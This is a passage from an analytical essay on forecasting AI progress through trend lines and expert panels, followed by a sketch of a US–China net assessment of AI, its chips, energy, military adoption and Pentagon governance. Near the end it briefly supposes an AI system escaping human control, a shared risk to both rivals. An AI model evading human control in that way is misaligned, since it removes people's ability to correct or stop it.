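| Doubling every 196 days, the rate since 2019 | 3.7 hours |
| Doubling every 129 days, the rate since 2023 | 5.9 hours |

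The experts seem to have assumed roughly the old rate, although METR had reported the faster one three months earlier.

The panel also gave dates for AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at 90 per cent of the work in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming they do, expected that agreement in 2050. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047. These dates are far later than the ones AI company leaders give, and the disagreement is still unresolved. Forecasts of what panelists will agree on are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected one such error, found by readers, in its own *Introducing LEAP*.

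### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many tests into one number. It adjusts for the difficulty of each test, so it can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one even if they took mostly different tests. The points have no meaning outside the scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year before September 2024 and has risen by 14 points a year since. That month, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

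Epoch AI fitted that line to the record-breaking models up to June 2026. It gives a score of 168 for early November, with a 90 per cent chance that the next record would fall between 164 and 174. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, and eight days later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The trend rises 14 points a year, so these models were about five months ahead of it.

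This suggests a break in the trend but isn't yet clear evidence of one. A score at the top edge of such an interval should occur about one time in twenty even if nothing has changed. Epoch AI also revises its estimates for individual models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and Epoch AI's November newsletter gives it 169. That three-point difference is half the gap between Fable 5.2 and the trend. The evidence for a break is a little stronger over a longer period. The best score rose 21 points in the year after November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro held the record with 153, which is about one and a half times the usual rate.

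Models are also more uneven than the index shows. Lee's separate scores for GPT-6 Astra are 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress. The tests leave out most of what an employee does. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

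### Where forecasters were too slow, and where too fast

Forecasts have underestimated AI most on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found that three sped up around 2024. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model automatically because a program can check each answer. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no speed-up. Another Epoch AI test, a complex board game described in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), suggests that models struggle to learn from experience.

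OpenAI's figures for its own research fall in between. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

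On METR's curve, Mythos, a model from April, has about an 80 per cent chance of completing a three-hour task. The gap between that and the 46 per cent on OpenAI's tasks is a rough measure of how much METR's tidy tasks overstate AI's ability, though the two figures come from different companies' models. But the rate of improvement looks similar. If OpenAI's tasks follow a curve of the same shape, the rise from 23 to 46 per cent means that the length of task its agents could handle grew by a factor of 3.7 in seven months, compared with 3.2 on METR's trend. Some of that growth may only reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over. A forecaster who took METR's horizon as a description of real research would have been too optimistic about what AI could do in any given month, but about right on how fast it was improving.

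Forecasts about physical and professional work have more often been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but the company did not start its first small service until 2025. Both men predicted that AI would take over a whole job, which requires handling rare cases and settling who is responsible for mistakes.

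| Subject | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal | 2030 or 2035 | July 2025 | 5 to 10 years too late |
| Essays, in the 2016 survey | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Too slow by most of a year |
| Truck driving, in the 2016 survey | 2027 | First services in 2025 | About right |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | First small service in 2025 | At least 5 years too early |
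| Carbon captured from air in 2024 | 0.32–0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | 30 to 60 times too high |

Adoption can also be fast. Customers have bought AI faster than forecasters expected, as in the survey that underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue by about half. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. However, revenue measures only subscriptions. A company can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon, but it needs much longer to reorganise its work.

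Large panels of forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, while people who expect an early transformation have sometimes overestimated it. The "AI 2027" scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, before research at Anthropic sped up.

### Do the military findings hold for AI?

Fye and colleagues found that experts are better at predicting whether a technology will arrive, while quantitative methods are better for predicting when. The AI record fits this finding well. The panel's experts gave a Millennium Prize solution better-than-even odds and were right, but they predicted the date poorly. Trend lines did better on timing. In the 2022 tournament, nobody's forecasts reliably beat a simple extrapolation, and Epoch AI's trend line was off by only about five months in November 2026.

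However, a trend line can predict only what it measures. Forecasters can't infer from an index score of 168 that a model will solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The index rose fairly steadily through 2026, while the number of famous problems solved jumped from a handful to dozens, probably because many were just beyond the abilities of earlier models. To forecast such events, forecasters have to judge how high a score they require, which brings back the experts' uncertainty.

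How accurate the AI forecasts look also depends on the scoring rule. The specialists' forecast of an olympiad gold medal by 2030 was entirely correct under Kott and Perconti's rule, which only requires a technology to exist by the stated date. The same forecast failed under Fye and colleagues' rule, which allows an eight-year forecast to miss by about two and a half years, because the medal came too early. A planner worried about a rival's sudden advance should prefer the stricter rule, because the danger is that the advance comes earlier than forecast.

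The finding that shorter horizons are safer holds only if we measure horizons by how much the technology changes, rather than in years. The tournament's forecasts looked less than three years ahead, and the panel's looked eight months ahead and was nearly out of date within three weeks. At METR's recent rate, the length of task AI can do doubles more than eight times in three years. Transistor counts took about 17 years to double that many times under the slower version of Moore's law. The two kinds of doubling aren't equivalent, but the comparison may explain why three-year AI forecasts have failed about as badly as military forecasts of more than a decade.

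The uncertainty in METR's doubling time, which runs from 104 to 158 days, shows the same thing:

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 3 years | Time from 17.4 hours to a 2,000-hour working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 days | 11 times | about 1,500 times | 1.9 years |
| 129 days | 7 times | about 360 times | 2.4 years |
| 158 days | 5 times | about 120 times | 3.0 years |

After three years, the highest growth figure is twelve times the lowest. As with the missile computers, the dates differ much less, by only about a year. Those dates assume that the trend continues, and METR has very few tasks long enough to test that assumption.

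Military forecasters did best on technology that handles information, and in the AI record, computing has also advanced faster than other fields. The tournament's participants underestimated language models and overestimated hydrogen plants. But the distinction between information and machinery is too coarse for AI. Designing a useful test and proving a theorem both involve only information, yet in 2026 AI was far better at proving theorems. Whether someone can check the result quickly and cheaply matters more for AI.

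### What happens to a trend when AI speeds up its own research

Every extrapolation assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep driving it at a similar rate, which is doubtful if AI does a growing share of AI research. METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress over the previous year and a half, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

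Few people had expected this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who often writes about this subject, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that AI companies had been reporting the acceleration for some time and that outsiders should have believed them. But the companies had an interest in reporting it. METR suggests two reasons its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests.

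A simple calculation shows why it matters what happens next. Suppose the index would rise 14 points a year without help from AI. The table compares that with a permanent speed-up of 1.7 times and with a research speed that starts at the normal rate and doubles every year:

| Points gained after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Permanent 1.7 times speed-up | 24 | 48 | 71 |
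| Speed doubles every year | 20 | 61 | 141 |

For the last row, the gain after T years is 14 × (2ᵀ − 1) / 0.693. After one year, the permanent speed-up is ahead by four points, too small a difference to detect in an index whose 90 per cent interval is about ten points wide. After three years, the case in the last row is ahead by 70 points, or five years of progress at the old rate. Much of the change will have happened before the data clearly show which path AI is on.

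Past data cannot settle which curve AI progress follows. Epoch AI compared eight curves by fitting each to early results and testing it on later ones. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, did best overall, but several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well. The Epoch index and METR's measure both began rising faster in 2024, but *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a shared flaw in measurement could explain this, so one does not necessarily confirm the other.

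Forecasters therefore have to study what might hold research back. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, considers why producing far more code need not make research much faster. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work that AI cannot speed up, making the coding eight times faster gives

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

times as much research. Even instant coding would only double it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa about how strict such limits are, and AI may learn to do the other half as well. METR itself saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. But Globaia, which summarised the study, reports that METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during its eleven weeks at Anthropic.

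## What would a net assessment of AI look like?

Even with a correct forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2028, planners would need a net assessment to judge which country will gain from it. The United States has not published one on AI, but there is enough public evidence about its competition with China to sketch one.

### The competition and the time span

A net assessment of AI should start with the question of which country will gain more power from AI, since a country might do so by using ordinary models well. Most American debate is about who will build AGI first, which is a worse starting question because it assumes that both countries want AGI and that building it is the same as benefiting from it.

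Net assessors usually look twenty to twenty-five years ahead. AI models go out of date in months, but power grids, chip factories and armed forces take decades to change, so an assessment of AI needs two time spans. One could run to about 2030 and cover which countries lead in chips and models, and the other could run to about 2045 and cover how each country uses them.

### What each side has

Most of the publicly available figures come from three accounts. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares computing power, models and talent. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), given to Congress in April 2026, describes China's AI industry in detail. A month later, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), by the head of the Pentagon's main AI office, described how the American armed forces use AI.

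| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in AI clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
| Company spending plans | $650 billion in 2026, by four companies | Over $53 billion in three years, by Alibaba |
| Notable models released in 2024 | 40 | 15 |
| Top AI researchers | Attracts the most talented | Trains close to half |
| State investment in energy and computing for AI | Tens of billions of dollars | $150–300 billion over recent decades |
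| Military use | Extensive, including in a war | Little public evidence |

The American lead in computing power is large, but its size is uncertain because nobody has a full list of AI clusters. China's main difficulty is making advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML cannot sell China its most advanced machines for printing circuits, so Chinese factories use older ones. These need several passes to print the finest patterns, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. China is still replacing imports. Chinese companies sold 41 per cent of the AI chips bought in China in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent of that market before 2023.

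China's electricity supply partly makes up for its weaker chips. Huawei connects hundreds of its chips into systems that perform well but use more electricity than American ones, and China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an assessment by an American think tank, warned that AI growth could take up to 8 per cent of American electricity by 2030 and that slow permits might hold back new supply. An assessor who compared only chips would therefore overstate the American advantage.

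Stanley's comparison of energy and computing investment has the opposite bias. It sets Chinese state spending against American federal spending, although private companies pay for most American data centres. He was also asking Congress for money. A fair comparison would count public and private spending on both sides, but nobody seems to have published one.

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models are fairly consistent. Chan puts China "several months or more" behind. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin, who had recently attended a classified briefing on the subject, says 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates about seven months. Public estimates rest mainly on released models, so a secret model on either side could make them wrong.

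The American lead in talent depends partly on people who grew up in China. If they stopped coming or went home, the United States would lose researchers and China would gain them.

Military use is the hardest part to compare. Stanley reports that Maven, a system that combines intelligence data and helps commanders find targets, has more than 50,000 users. He also says that Maven and a related data system helped American forces strike over 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran, and cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. But the number of targets struck measures effort rather than success, and Iran is a much weaker opponent than China. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no similar evidence about its forces.

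### Does America build while China adopts?

The asymmetry writers mention most often is that Americans concentrate on the frontier, meaning the most capable models, while the Chinese concentrate on diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use. China's national plans aim to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and Chan says policymakers there are not trying to achieve AGI. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, so developers around the world can adapt them and run them on their own computers. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, people have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones. The American company Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. China is also strong in machines that use AI. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

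Chan's own testimony also contains evidence against the contrast. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving AGI. American companies lead in self-driving cars, perhaps the most demanding use of AI in the physical world, and earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do. Stanley told Congress the reverse of the usual story, saying that American forces "excel at adoption and fielding" and that their adversaries can win only by controlling the production of AI. Both could be right, since Stanley was talking about armed forces and Chan mostly about the economy, though Stanley was also praising his own office's work.

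CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) looks at Chinese policy in four ways and concludes that it is a messy mixture. AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities, but it isn't the guiding aim there, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

The contrast therefore seems real for governments but much weaker for companies, and it may be temporary. Chan explains that Chinese companies work so hard on efficiency largely because they lack chips and capital. An asymmetry is useful to a net assessor only if it lasts, and a preference is likely to last longer than a shortage. Chinese chipmakers reportedly aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. If they succeed and Chinese companies use most of the new chips to train much larger models, the shortage was the main cause of the focus on efficiency.

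American analysts could repeat either of two old mistakes. They could assume that China must want AGI because American companies do, which would be mirror-imaging. Or they could decide that China wants only useful, modest AI, and be as wrong as the estimators who thought in the 1960s that the Soviets wanted only a modest missile force.

### Export controls as a long competition

American export controls on chips show how the two sides react to each other. In 2022 and 2023 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Chinese companies responded by designing models that use only part of their network for each word and by storing the models' numbers less precisely to save memory. Some also used distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, and others used smuggled chips or rented computers abroad. American companies then shared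 information about distillation so that they could block it.

Chan thinks the controls have slowed China down but may speed up its chip industry in the long run. To measure that long-run effect, an assessor would have to know what China would have spent on chips without the controls. Measuring the effect of American bombers on Soviet air defences raised the same problem. China founded its largest chipmakers around the 1990s and announced in 2014 that it meant to lead the industry by 2030, so some of the recent growth would have happened anyway.

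Whether the controls are good policy depends heavily on the time span. If AI determines the balance of power by 2030, delaying China by a year or two could be very valuable. If the competition runs to 2045, the United States may have gained that delay but also helped create a rival with a complete chip industry of its own.

### Where a military revolution can stall

Even a clear lead in AI does not bring power by itself. According to CNAS, AGI would also have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and attempts to turn it into power could sometimes fail. Armed forces have often failed to do this with earlier inventions. In 1870 the French army had an early machine gun, but mostly used it like artillery, too far from the enemy to do much good.

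*Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (Hundley, 1999), a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, examines the history of military revolutions. It describes a chain that runs from a new technology to a device, then a working system, an idea of how to fight with it, and finally the doctrine and organisation to fight that way. A revolution can stall at any link. The left column below gives Hundley's seven reasons why revolutions stall, and the right column applies them to AI with invented examples.

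| Why a revolution stalls | What this could look like with AI |
|---|---|
| The technology exists, but the planned device is impractical | A model can fly a drone, but needs a computer too heavy for the drone to carry |
| Nobody can turn the device into a working system | A model recognises tanks, but the army's sensors cannot send it pictures in time |
| Nobody has a concept for using the system | A headquarters receives AI agents and gives them only paperwork |
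| The concept is wrong or incomplete | AI speeds up air strikes in a war that air strikes cannot win |
| Military culture rejects the concept | Officers refuse to let software direct a battle |
| The organisation would have to change too much | Drone swarms need few people, but officers win promotion by commanding many |
| The new force does not fit national strategy | A country builds AI weapons for quick attacks, while its strategy is to defend its allies |

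The Pentagon has already run into some of these obstacles. The first models in Project Maven, which began in 2017, could search drone video for threats, but Stanley recalls that analysts were working with PowerPoint slides and "eight disconnected screens". The models became useful only after engineers joined military units and rebuilt the units' workflows.

The Pentagon also keeps reorganising the offices in charge of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, reports that the Pentagon replaced its Joint AI Center in 2022 and moved the successor, the Chief Digital and AI Office, lower in the hierarchy in 2025. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) adds that the office responsible for safe and lawful use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. This shortage of safety staff could slow adoption,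 because the Pentagon's own theory, according to GAO, was that soldiers would adopt AI faster if they trusted it.

A new organisation might help with the fifth and sixth obstacles. Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and officials received deadlines for it two months later (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A separate command could promote people who are good at this kind of warfare, instead of leaving them to compete with pilots and ship captains.

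A simple sum shows how much adoption matters:

lead in use = lead in capability + (rival's adoption time − own adoption time)

Suppose the United States has a new capability seven months before China but takes 36 months to put it into use, while China takes 24. China would then be ready five months before the United States, because its 12-month advantage in adoption outweighs its seven-month delay. These adoption times are invented. Reliable ones would be more useful to an assessor than a better estimate of the gap between the two countries' models.

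### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

Some people think that self-improving AI would make these obstacles unimportant. Their argument assumes that AI will become able to do most AI research, that shortages of chips, electricity or ideas will not stop the improvement that follows, that the rival will not be able to steal or copy the results in time, and that the leading country will be able to turn its advantage into power before the rival responds.

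A numerical example shows the argument's appeal. Suppose one country's AI is seven months behind another's. If AI normally improves by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the gap is about 8 points. Suppose also that each country's research speed starts doubling every year once its AI reaches a certain level, and that the follower's AI reaches that level seven months after the leader's.

| Time since the leader's research began to accelerate | Gap with steady progress | Gap with accelerating progress |
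|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 points | 8 points |
| 1 year | 8 points | 13 points |
| 2 years | 8 points | 27 points |
| 3 years | 8 points | 54 points |

The follower is still only seven months behind, but after three years those seven months equal almost four years of progress at the old rate. If power depends on the gap in ability at a given moment, the leader may be able to do things the follower cannot stop. But if each improvement takes more than seven months to put to use, the follower will match it before the leader has gained much from it.

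Hundley's history gives some support to both sides. He finds that military revolutions have probably failed as often as they have succeeded, that they often take a long time, and that the inventor of a technology is often not the first to exploit it fully. But he also finds that the first country to use a new way of fighting in combat frequently gains an "enormous and immediate" advantage. The method's value is often in doubt until then, so a rival may not know it needs to hurry.

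The best reply to Hundley is that none of his revolutions involved a technology that could help militaries adopt it. A sufficiently capable AI could propose a concept of operations, test it in millions of simulated battles and train the soldiers. It would have more trouble getting generals to accept the concept, or building factories and ships in a few months.

The third premise is also doubtful, because a country falling behind has other options. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reproduce AGI if China develops it first, and Chinese planners have good reason to do the same. A losing side could also attack its rival's computers. Stanley reports that Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

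METR's finding that research at Anthropic has sped up is some evidence for the first premise. The other three remain largely untested. If each of the four has a 60 per cent chance of being true, provided the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is about 13 per cent (0.6⁴). The outcome would then be unlikely, but 13 per cent is a high chance for something that could end the competition. The argument is most convincing for cyberattacks, which need only software and computers, and least convincing for anything that depends on factories or on taking and holding territory.

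### What earlier assessments add

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment studied AI in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. According to Defense One, the study compared developments in robotics and AI to the "Cambrian explosion," when many new kinds of animal appeared. It concluded that war would become cheaper and faster, and that expensive equipment such as $90 million jets would give less of an advantage. The war in Ukraine has largely confirmed this. The study predicted the direction of change better than most of the technology forecasts from 2000, but it looked much less far ahead.

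The study formed the basis of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a public paper by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan that Harvard's Belfer Center published in 2017. Allen and Chan compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computer networks and biotechnology, and assessed how well the American government had managed those four technologies. The comparison showed that keeping a lead can conflict with preventing accidents and misuse, a conflict that a study of the military balance alone would probably miss.

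Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, also drew on the 2016 study. They treat power as having many elements, such as population, industry and geography, each with its own weight. A major invention can add an element, change the weights, or change what states want. Railways made steel more valuable, for example, and the Industrial Revolution gave states a way to grow rich without conquering land. For AI, they expect computing power and organisations that can manage data and machine errors to become elements of power in their own right. Assessments often miss this because they ask only how much better AI will make existing ships and aircraft. But Daniels and Chang doubt that anyone can measure power with a single formula, so an assessor can use their framework to decide what to examine but not to determine who is ahead.

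SCSP tried to judge who was ahead in 2025 and rated leadership in AI as "contested", with moderate confidence. A one-word rating cannot show that the United States leads in computing power while China has more electricity. Much of the evidence was also from 2023 and 2024, so it was already out of date when the assessment was published.

The CNAS report of August 2026 comes closest to a full assessment. It describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political effects that follow from the others. It then works through four phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it. CNAS calls this "informed speculation" and assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, so its analysis does not depend on any forecast date. The phases would be hard to use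 if nobody could tell when AGI had arrived, as CNAS acknowledges.

### More than two players

A net assessment normally compares governments, but American companies build the best models and own most of the computers that run them. Segal notes that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government budgeted about $3.3 billion for non-military AI research in 2025. Governments cannot assume that companies will cooperate. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, even as the armed forces were using its Claude model in the war with Iran. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party controls its companies more firmly, and he counts this stable relationship among China's advantages. The same control could make Chinese companies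 less willing to try things the party has not approved.

Other countries control things that both rivals need. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Daniels and Chang point out that medium-sized powers have sometimes adopted inventions faster than large ones. Segal reports that such countries hope to gain as much from using AI well as others do from inventing it. He doubts that they can stop depending on the two leaders, and warns that they will never catch up if AI starts to improve itself rapidly and still needs enormous amounts of computing power and money.

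AI systems may also become actors in the competition themselves. If one escaped human control, the country that built it could lose power without its rival gaining any, and both could suffer. A net assessor who subtracts one side's strength from the other's would miss that. This shared risk also gives the two governments a reason to cooperate while they compete. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports one small step toward cooperation, although this is the American treasury secretary's account of a conversation.

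### A provisional diagnosis

Andrew Marshall first wanted to know whether the United States had a problem. On the public evidence, it has one in AI, though not because China has better models. The American lead depends on electricity supplies that are slow to expand, researchers trained in China, and companies that the government does not control. The US armed forces also struggle to reorganise around what those companies produce.

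The size of this problem depends on how soon AI can do most AI research. If that happens before 2030, computing power will matter most, and the United States has far more of it than China. If it takes much longer, adoption and energy will matter more, and China's position will improve as its chip industry grows. The main causes of the problem lie in American institutions, so an intelligence agency that studied only China would not find them.

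This diagnosis implies that the best Chinese models will stay within about a year of the best American ones through 2028, and that American forces will keep receiving models faster than they learn to use them. A two-year gap would show that computing power matters more than the diagnosis implies. If American units reorganised around each new generation of models within months, the diagnosis would be wrong about the armed forces.

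### Who is supposed to do this work?

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) assigns part of this job to a new Pentagon committee and requires the defence secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's second-highest military officer, co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the head of the Pentagon's AI office.

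The committee has six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI;
- analyse where the technology is heading over several time horizons;
- assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- analyse how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's own operations and commanders;
- write a strategy for adopting AI safely, with measurable goals and ways for people to override it;
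- analyse the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop defences.

The committee has to meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The unclassified part of the report must be public. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

The third and fourth duties together come close to a net assessment, because they cover both sides. But the members must also write the policy and strategy, which gives them the kind of stake in the answer that Marshall wanted analysts to avoid. Several members also help run services that could lose money or people if AI replaced their ships and aircraft. They are unlikely to propose that replacement themselves, though they are well placed to act if somebody else concludes it is needed.

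It isn't clear that the committee exists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met, and none had appeared by early December. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee or its meetings, so the committee may have met in private. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and that busy members may pass the work to subordinates who write a report just to satisfy the law.

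*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists the questions the senator has told the committee he wants answered, and they are good ones for a net assessor. He asks how large the gap with China is, what information would make that estimate more precise, whether self-improving AI could give one side a lasting lead, and how well the United States could detect secret Chinese data centres. In June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed a permanent group to assess China's progress towards AGI at least once a year. Its assessments would cover only adversaries, so they would be intelligence estimates rather than net assessments.

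Responsibility is spread across several other bodies. The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its website now names only two of its leaders, and the Pentagon would not confirm who runs Maven, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the White House's own "Super Intelligence Force". The force first met in October and set up a study of AI's risks, according to *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (Reuters, 2026). The Office of Net Assessment has the most relevant experience, but it is smaller than it was before Hegseth closed it.

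Britain's Ministry of Defence created the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge after a defence review in 2021. The office combines net assessment with war games, outside academic advice and "red teams", which look for faults in the ministry's plans. Like Marshall's office, it was meant to advise the defence secretary directly. Unlike the American committee, it has no fixed end date and was not made up of the people who run the armed services. But it covers defence in general, so its small staff has to divide its attention between AI and other subjects, such as Russia and the state of the army.

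The British office also shows how hard it is to judge such work from outside. Its first director, the historian Rob Johnson, left in 2024 and then told the Financial Times that Britain's armed forces were not ready for a conflict of any scale. A net assessment should contain candid findings like this about one's own side, but the public heard this one only after he had left.
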